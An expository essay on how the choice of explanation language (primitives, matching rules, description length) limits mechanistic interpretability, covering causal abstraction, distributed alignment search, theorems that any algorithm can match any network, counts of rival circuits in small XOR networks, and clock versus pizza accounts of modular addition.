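# How the choice of explanation language limits what mechanistic interpretability can discover

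## What an explanation language is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, so nobody wrote down the method the finished network uses. The AI company Anthropic (2025) describes the aim of the field as putting a network's internal transformations into "human-understandable language". The word "language" can be taken literally, because every account of a mechanism uses a set of terms, and the choice of terms partly determines what the account can contain.

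### The parts of a network

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every number or vector it computes between input and output is called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers learned during training, stay the same.

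At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. A standard layer does this twice. Its attention module moves information between positions: it contains several heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for every position, how much weight to give the other positions, then brings over a weighted mix of what they hold. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write the layer, minus some rescaling, as two additions:

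h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLP blocks. This is largely why researchers can ask what one component contributed.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces some behaviour. The standard example involves induction heads. Given the string "ABABA", a language model can predict that "B" comes next. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) summarises the usual account, in which some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. The paper adds that a stricter definition of "mechanistic" would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would then be only part of the explanation, which would also have to cover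 how the network recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to "B" leads to predicting "B".

Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. They point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when the network has enough neurons for every concept, and that the methods for separating superposed concepts also return readable results where there is no superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues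 (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned ones that researchers had introduced to replace them. So researchers have not agreed on the natural parts of a network, which they need to identify before they can name them.

### More than predicting outputs

Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and return the same result. Similarly, an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs might describe a different method from the one the network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The paper places explanatory faithfulness using the neuroscientist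 David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. Anyone with a neural network's weights can list every multiplication in its implementation, but the algorithm is still missing.

Listing a model's multiplications therefore does little to explain it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle what a model can do by observing that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. In their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation that produces the phenomenon. Researchers test such an explanation by changing a part and checking whether the rest changes as the explanation predicts.

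Decoding a fact from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses it, because later parts of the network may not depend on it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. For example, the question "How does the model do addition?" is incomplete unless we specify which sums we mean.

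### Primitives, rules, match and cost

An explanation language has four parts. Its primitives are the units it uses without further explanation. Its rules of combination specify how larger descriptions are built from primitives. Its matching rule links each piece of a description to some part of the network and defines what counts as agreement between them. Without this rule, a description is just a separate program that gives the same answers as the network. The last part is a measure of complexity, usually description length, which is the number of symbols or bits needed to write an explanation.

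An explanation's description length is defined only relative to a vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), write it as |E|_B, the length in bits of an explanation E given a background theory B. For example, "It takes a Fourier transform" is a short explanation if the reader already knows the term, but a long one if the term must first be built up from sines and cosines. The paper distinguishes description length from parsimony, which counts the entities an explanation posits, and from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony is the easiest to abuse, because it counts an entity as one no matter how complicated the entity is.

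Four families of language do most of the work in this field.

The primitives of a program language are operations, such as selecting positions in a sequence or adding up values, and an explanation is a short program built from them. The best-known family, RASP, consists of small languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

The primitives of a causal model are named variables and the functions that link them. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. If they do, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

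A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in activation space. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates any given activation vector. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. Training determines the primitives, and people label them afterwards.

If an explanation language uses neurons as its primitives, they don't have to be learned and need almost no matching to the network, because each neuron is already part of it. The difficulty is in saying what a given neuron does.

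### Counting bits without a word for counting

The choice of explanation language can affect how long an explanation has to be. Suppose a network receives five bits and outputs 1 when at least three of them are on. Suppose the explanation language can only say that a particular bit is on and combine such statements into an OR of ANDs. The explanation is then "(A and B and C) or (A and B and D) or ...", with one term for each of the ten ways to choose three bits from five.

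No shorter formula of this form works. For any input with exactly three bits on, some clause must be true. If that clause left out one of the three bits, switching that bit off would keep the clause true with only two bits on, and the formula would give the wrong answer. So the clause must include all three bits, which makes it false for every other input with exactly three on. There are ten such inputs, so the formula needs ten clauses. The same argument gives 6,435 clauses of eight bits each for "at least eight of fifteen", and about 300 million clauses for "at least sixteen of thirty-one".

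A language can also include a primitive that counts, such as the threshold function, which Jukna (2012) defines in *Boolean Function Complexity* as one that outputs 1 exactly when x₁ + ... + xₙ ≥ k. In that language, each of the three explanations is one comparison, and only n and k change.

Loosening the rules of combination also helps, but less than one might hope. With a third layer, a formula is an OR of ANDs of ORs. If each innermost OR reads at most three inputs, the bound proved in *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) implies that the smallest formula for a majority of n bits still grows like 1.28ⁿ, compared with almost 2ⁿ for two layers. This explosive growth stops only if the rules let the number of layers grow with the number of bits. One can then build an adder from AND, OR and NOT gates, and if the rules also allow the reuse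 of intermediate results, the number of gates need only be proportional to the number of bits. But a reader of the circuit diagram still has to recognize that it is an adder, which amounts to inventing the counting primitive.

Counting happens to suit neural networks. A single neuron with a weight of 1 on each of the five bits and a bias of −2, with negative results cut off at zero, gives a positive output exactly when three or more bits are on. The same neuron takes ten clauses to describe in the OR-of-ANDs language. But counting is not the better primitive in general. "(A and B) or (C and D)" is very short in the logical language, and no single comparison on a weighted sum can express it. The weights of A and B would have to add up to at least the threshold, and so would those of C and D, while the weights of A and C, and those of B and D, would have to fall short of it. This is impossible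 because both pairs of sums have the same total.

### Three ways a language can limit discovery

An explanation language may have no way to describe a mechanism, or the description may be so long that nobody will search for it or read it. The language may also be so permissive that researchers can use it to describe a mechanism the network does not contain.

If we keep the five-bit network but restrict clauses to two bits, the language contains no correct description of the network, however long, because by the argument above every clause in a correct formula must name at least three bits. This is dangerous because a search can still find a formula that is mostly right. The formula "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C) or (D and E)" gives the right answer on 28 of the 32 possible inputs. A researcher who accepted 88 per cent agreement would report that the network sorts its inputs into a group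 of three and a group of two, although the network has no such grouping.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports something like the missing description in GPT-2, a small language model in which earlier researchers had identified the jobs of certain attention heads. A vocabulary of four attention primitives, for heads that attend to things like the previous token or the token's own position, recovered 13 of 16 reference heads. It missed two heads that steer attention away from a repeated name and one that serves as a backup for copying a name to the output. The paper attributes the misses to the vocabulary, which lacked the relational terms needed to describe those heads. That seems plausible, although the sample was only 90 texts and the threshold for recovery was a correlation of 0.30. Confirming this explanation would require showing that a richer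 vocabulary recovers the three heads.

An overly long explanation is harder to find and harder to understand. A researcher choosing which eight-bit clauses over fifteen bits to include faces 2 to the power of 6,435 candidate formulas, but has only fifteen thresholds to try with the counting primitive. Even if someone produced the correct list of 6,435 clauses, a reader probably wouldn't recognize that it means "more than half". Millière and Buckner similarly argue that one could write out a whole language model as a single enormous composite function, correct in every detail, without explaining anything about what the model does in a given context.

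In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines form concepts that people lack. They concede to their critics that ordinary words could probably describe any such concept, given enough of them. In reply, they imagine replacing the word "house" with its full description every time. The speaker would lose brevity, and would also lose "houseboat" and "courthouse", because a paragraph does not combine with other words as a noun does. Losing the ability to combine words seems more serious for interpretability, where the explanation of one component has to be used in explaining the next.

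A matching rule can also be too permissive. Suppose a different network stores the sixteen accepted inputs as a lookup table and never adds anything up. The explanation "It counts the bits and compares the total with three" is false, but it matches the network's output on all 32 inputs, so a rule that requires only equal outputs accepts it. A rule that also requires a count somewhere in the activations may accept it too. The early activations still contain the five bits, and if the researcher may use any function to read the count from them, they can choose one that adds the bits, which the network itself never does.

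Milder versions of this are common in practice. Researchers often interpret a direction in activation space by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that this procedure often produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions. In BERT, an older language model, human annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. English is a very permissive explanation language when the matching rule is that the examples look alike to the person interpreting them.

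Circuits can mislead in a similar way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested existing methods on data that the model handled by two different mechanisms. The methods returned one circuit that merged the two, and it scored about as well on faithfulness as the circuits found separately. The high score was an accurate measure of faithfulness, but the merged circuit wrongly suggested that the model used a single mechanism.

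Easing one of these limits worsens the other. Extra primitives and a looser matching rule make it more likely that the true mechanism has a short description, but they also make it more likely that mechanisms the model doesn't have can be described briefly.

### Starting from concepts or from components

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods by where the researcher begins. A concept-first method starts with a concept the network might use and "identifies network components for given roles". Its typical tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A component-first method, or reverse engineering, "identifies the roles of network components". The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does, and tests them.

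Probes need labelled examples, so they can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. On the five-bit network, a researcher who suspected counting could label inputs by their count and make quick progress, but one who suspected a rule about pairs would never create those labels. The review gives a real example in modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do it with ordinary carrying, but a small transformer trained on the task learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and would have had little reason to probe for it beforehand.

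Reverse engineering avoids that problem, which is why Sharkey and colleagues consider it necessary for systems that may think in unfamiliar ways. But the researcher still decides whether to divide the network into heads, neurons or learned directions, and then describes the parts in vocabulary brought from elsewhere. Even circuit discovery, the most developed component-first procedure, begins with a concept-first step, because someone has to define the task and collect examples of it. Methods that learn the parts automatically also rely on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations "theory-laden" and give the example of the sparse autoencoder, which learns features from data but assumes in advance that they are rarely active and combine by addition.

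Concept-first work is still sensible when the question is already specific, such as whether a model represents the sentiment of a sentence. It is weak at finding what nobody anticipated, but some evidence suggests that people can expand their vocabulary to include a network's unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe a project that extracted chess concepts unknown to human players from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. The four top grandmasters who were taught these concepts all learned them.

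## Theorems and exhaustive counts of valid explanations

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than comparing outputs because it also requires the network and the proposed algorithm to respond the same way to interventions. Two results from 2025 show how many explanations can pass such tests. One is a theorem that any algorithm can match any network, and the other is an exhaustive count of the explanations that fit some very small networks.

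### Swapping values in a two-variable algorithm

Suppose an algorithm computes "P and Q" by copying P into a variable V₁ and Q into a variable V₂, then answering "true" if both are true. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compared this algorithm with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false), and two neurons:

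H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

To test whether H₁ plays the role of V₁, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which means running a base input but setting one internal variable to the value it has on a second input, the source. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), intervening on V₁ in the algorithm makes V₁ true while V₂ stays true, so the output changes to "true". In the network, the same intervention on H₁ sets it to 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false".

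An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the network, translated into the algorithm's terms, has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In this example, there are 32 possible single swaps (four bases, four sources and two variables), and the outputs match for 30 of them, giving an IIA of 94 per cent.

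The two failures occur because each neuron mixes x₁ and x₂. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the neuron values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates, Y₁ and Y₂, that equal x₁ and x₂. To swap Y₁, the researcher rotates the activations for the base and source inputs, copies the first coordinate from source to base, and rotates the result back into neuron values. All 32 swaps now agree with the algorithm. The network and the algorithm are unchanged, and only the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, is different.

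### Learning the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation in a layer with thousands of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. Training then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for everything the algorithm ignores. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

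DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The original experiments gave perfect scores under this assumption. In one, a small network received four objects and had to determine whether the first pair and the last pair were both equal or both unequal. DAS found an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them.

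In another case, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by one word. The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the first word entailed the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and again the IIA was 100 per cent. But Geiger and colleagues could split the corresponding subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored the two words there, and the entailment relation could still be worked out from them. A perfect IIA therefore did not show whether "entailment" or "a pair of words" better described what the network stored.

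### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible function. The paper proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task.

The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are. Second, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, so that no information about the input is lost. The paper proves that transformers almost surely do this while their weights are still random, ignoring rounding errors. Third, every layer must have activations that would produce each possible output. Fourth, the network must be large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right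 order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer. Fifth, the network must solve the task. Language models roughly meet the technical conditions, although some may have words in their vocabulary that they can never output.

The "P and Q" network is small enough to show how the proof works. One odd algorithm for this task first checks whether P and Q are equal, stores the result in a variable E, and answers "true" if E and P are both true. It gives the right answer for all four inputs. The network only adds up weighted inputs and has no step that tests for equality, but with a suitable map the algorithm can still pass the test for a valid explanation of the network.

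The inputs are numbered 1 to 4 in the order of the table. The map sends the network's activations on input 1 to the pair (1, 1), those on input 2 to (2, 2), and so on, so either coordinate alone identifies the input. The researcher lets the first coordinate stand for E, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "unequal". Swapping this coordinate from source 1 into base 2 gives (1, 2), a hybrid that the network never produces by itself. The map must then turn the hybrid back into neuron values, and the researcher can choose which ones. P and Q are equal on input 1, and P is true on input 2, so the algorithm's answer should be "true". The researcher therefore sends (1, 2) to a pair of neuron values that add up to more than 1.8. Handling all twelve hybrids this way gives an IIA of 100 per cent.

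Sutter and colleagues carry out the same construction layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. Because there are more real numbers than inputs, every input can have its own value in each coordinate, and unused activations always remain for the hybrids.

The map has to run the algorithm to determine where to send each hybrid. The network only supplies activations that lead to each answer. The match is therefore uninformative, because the map contains the algorithm whether or not the network does.

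### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network of adjustable size and trained it in the usual way.

They began with the equality task. With rotations, the algorithm that computes two equalities fitted the early layers of a small network well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the network computes the equalities early and then merges them. With the more powerful map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

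The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. The team tested it on models from the open Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The IIA was 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these random models, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

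As training went on, smaller maps were enough to succeed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to have made the variable easier to read and change, which IIA measured with only the largest map could not show.

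The learned maps also had limits. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable scored near 50 per cent with every type of map, which is about chance for a question with two possible answers. The theorem suggests that a perfect map exists, and the authors found signs that the network kept the necessary information, so they blame their map's limited capacity. On the language task, a map trained with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

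### The older argument about physical systems

Philosophers had already met a version of this problem. One early theory held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's successive states to those of the computation. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label those states as the successive steps of a program, the rock runs that program by this standard. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts these "triviality arguments", which Hilary Putnam made famous in 1988 and John Searle in 1992.

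David Chalmers replied that a computation has more structure than a sequence of labels. In his account, each state of a computation has several components. A physical system implements the computation only if each component corresponds to a part of the system, and the parts influence one another as the components do. Such conditions also cover what would happen in other circumstances, and many philosophers assumed they would exclude the rock.

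Causal abstraction imposes conditions of this kind, since it separates the variables and tests what happens when one of them changes. The theorem shows that a sufficiently contrived map can still satisfy these conditions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat it as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, which plausibly applies to all the causal accounts that philosophers had proposed. But the theorem covers only systems that already give the right output for every input, so it doesn't apply to the rock. Putnam's argument didn't have this requirement.

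### Restricting, pricing or testing the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which would be reasonable if networks stored their variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can use curved representations.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" using a direction n in its activations, with negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. A neuron g is then added that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. Because g connects to nothing later in the model, the model's behavior does not change. A researcher might then propose that the model gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural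 ones.

Let "the man" have the values (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (+1, −0.5). A rotation of 45 degrees gives a coordinate proportional to g + n. Copying that coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" moves the activations to (0, +0.5), and the verb becomes plural, as the absurd algorithm predicts. The rotation turns a difference in gender into a change along the number direction, although the model never connects the two. If that change is too small, a linear map can stretch it, but a rotation cannot. The paper proves that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

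A more worrying case involves a plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, so it might plausibly compute a "carry the one" variable. Searches using rotations had failed to find one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear transformation of two coordinates, and swapping the supposed carry variable then changed the answer as predicted. But when they deleted those two coordinates, the model still scored 98.8 per cent. It seems hardly to need them for addition, though the researchers caution that networks can compensate for deleted parts. The same carry signal could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

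Another option is to penalise the map's complexity. Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a concept that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies proposed for probes, including measuring how much a probe can memorise and adding its description length to its score, but report that researchers never agreed on one.

The map's complexity also depends on how it is written. The theorem's map would be enormous as a reversible neural network, but might take only a few lines as a computer program that can call the network. The program would number the inputs, run the algorithm on each hybrid, and pick the first unused activations that give the right answer. It would be hopelessly slow, but its description could be shorter than that of a rotation of only 16 neurons, which has 120 adjustable numbers. A penalty on description length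 could therefore favour the contrived map, unless it also counted running time or fixed the form of the map in advance.

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to require generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map gives a researcher real control over the network, but they argue that not every such implementation is a good explanation.

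Their example is the equality task with four bits. The natural circuit compares the first two bits and stores the result as B₁, compares the last two and stores the result as B₂, then compares B₁ with B₂. Another circuit also stores B₁, but its second variable, D, is the final answer for all four bits. No variable in this circuit stores B₂, but comparing B₁ with D always gives B₂, so an invertible relabelling turns the second circuit into the first. Setting B₁ to 1 in the relabelled circuit means setting B₁ to 1 in the second circuit and also rewiring D to compare only the last two bits. The second circuit implements the natural algorithm under the formal definition.

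The difference would matter on new inputs. If a child compares shapes and faces using the natural algorithm, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations of networks to support similar predictions. The map that failed on new names would not meet this standard. The new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to find the explanation, because the parasite features scored well on held-out examples similar to the ones used to find them. This reply seems the most useful, because it tests the map against the network's behaviour instead of relying on a guess about how the network stores things. Researchers would still have to decide which new inputs an explanation ought to cover.

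Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a mechanism without naming the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the variants' activations are as similar across the two networks as within each one. To test the method, they hand-coded six algorithms as transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. The method still relies on the linear assumption because it measures similarity with linear maps, and a high score doesn't show what the shared mechanism is.

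### Every explanation of a small XOR network

The theorem depends on an extremely flexible map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower language in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and still found many conflicting explanations. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The explanation language was Boolean gates, so every variable had to be 0 or 1, and a mapping specified which of a neuron's activations counted as 0 and which as 1.

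One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of assigning a logic gate to each neuron so that the assignments were consistent across layers. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 across all 85.

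They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings grew from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

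Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had too much spare capacity, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the Boolean language. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. In a language with numbers it is a sum, but in a Boolean language it is OR if 1 counts as true and AND if only 2 does. The rest of the network may rule one of these out. For example, if a second neuron is active only when both inputs are on, and the output subtracts twice its value from the sum, the network computes XOR. Only the OR label then works for the first neuron, because the output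 has to distinguish no active inputs from one.

If we add a copy of the first neuron and split its connection to the output equally between the two copies, at least one copy must be labelled OR, but the other can be either OR or AND, so there are three valid ways to label the pair. Both copies still compute the same sum, and the three labellings describe no difference in what the network does. A language with addition would not produce them.

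The 85 circuits arise for a different reason, because the researchers counted them before assigning any gates. The only test was whether part of the network could do the task by itself. If a network has two routes to the answer, each may pass, even though the intact network uses both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out, which would count against a circuit that omits an active route. The 159 mappings probably reflect both problems. Boolean variables allow several dividing lines, and XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so few swaps could expose a wrong mapping.

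### Counting circuits in language models

Several studies have since looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the different circuits were functionally interchangeable, so they could all describe one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found alternative circuits that were not interchangeable, so such choices can change the reported mechanism.

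*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative explanations. A network's answer often depends on the sum of many contributions. With n connections, there are 2ⁿ subsets, so many subsets with little overlap have almost the same total. If the network's answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change it. By this argument, alternatives should be more common when a model is confident. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found instead that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The margin therefore can't fully explain why alternatives exist. The same study compared two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and giving it a value from another input, and their results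 for the same neurons disagreed completely. Since the vocabulary was also the same, the disagreement comes from the test.

Asking for the smallest circuit can sometimes leave only one valid explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The study ran interchange interventions on all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough to carry the answer, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. The smallest circuit was therefore unique in those five models, at least when the units were whole heads, but this doesn't show what the heads compute.

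### What changing the language costs

Preferring the shortest explanation looks like a neutral way to choose, but its length depends on the language. A classic result about Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem, limits how much. Call a language universal if it can express every possible program, as Python can when memory is unlimited. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

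K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language U. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in language U and put it in front of the shortest V program. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

The constant hardly matters when explanations differ by millions of bits, but it can change which of two short explanations is shorter. Suppose two universal languages are identical except that the first has a primitive for counting, and the second needs 60 bits to define it. A counting mechanism takes 20 bits to describe in the first language and 80 in the second. A rival explanation that lists combinations of inputs takes 50 bits in both, so counting is the shorter explanation only in the first language. If a network contained a hundred such mechanisms, the second language would need the definition only once. The counting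 explanation would take 2,060 bits in that language and the lists 5,000, so counting would be shorter in both languages.

Any chosen mechanism can be given the shortest description by changing the language. Starting from a universal language, we let "0" stand for the chosen mechanism and put a "1" in front of every existing program. The new language is still universal, and each existing program is only one bit longer.

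The theorem does not cover languages that are not universal. There is no fixed limit on how much longer an explanation can get when an OR of ANDs replaces counting, which is why the number of clauses in the earlier majority example grew from ten to about 300 million.

Even among universal languages, the constant in the invariance theorem is large compared with the differences between small mechanisms. The XOR network had 45,702 explanations, and a 16-bit number can identify any one of them in a list. An interpreter for a practical programming language is far longer than 16 bits, so the theorem cannot be used to determine which of those explanations is the simplest.

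## The same mechanism described in different vocabularies

Méloux and colleagues listed rival explanations of one small network by computer. Research teams studying arithmetic tasks have reached rival explanations without such a search, each using its own vocabulary. Some of these explanations can be translated into one another, some give conflicting accounts of what the network does, and some describe networks that work differently.

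### Addition on a circle

In modular addition on a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 comes to 2, because 9 is one full turn plus 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on this task turn addition into rotation. The network places each number a at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the number of hours and the frequency k sets how far each step goes round the circle. It then scores every candidate answer c by

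cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, the score is cos(2π(9 − c)/7). At c = 2 the angle is a full turn, so the score is 1, while the neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. This lead shrinks as p grows, and at p = 59 it is less than 0.006. Adding the scores from several frequencies restores it. With p = 7 and frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer, 2, scores 3 and each of the other six scores −0.5.

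We can know that the numbers lie on a circle without knowing how the network combines two of them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which can only add its inputs together. Rotating by the sum of two angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The network with ordinary attention, which can multiply, behaved much as Nanda and colleagues had described, and Zhong and colleagues named its method the clock.

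The network with constant attention used a different method, which they named the pizza. It averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, but the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart. The resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

On the seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. With k = 1, the clock method gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza method gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the clock. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order, so they can compensate where this one gives a low score. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three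 circles it was 91.4 per cent.

The extra factor distinguishes the pizza method from the clock method. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. A second test measured whether small changes to the two inputs affected the scores in the same way, as the pizza method requires. The similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

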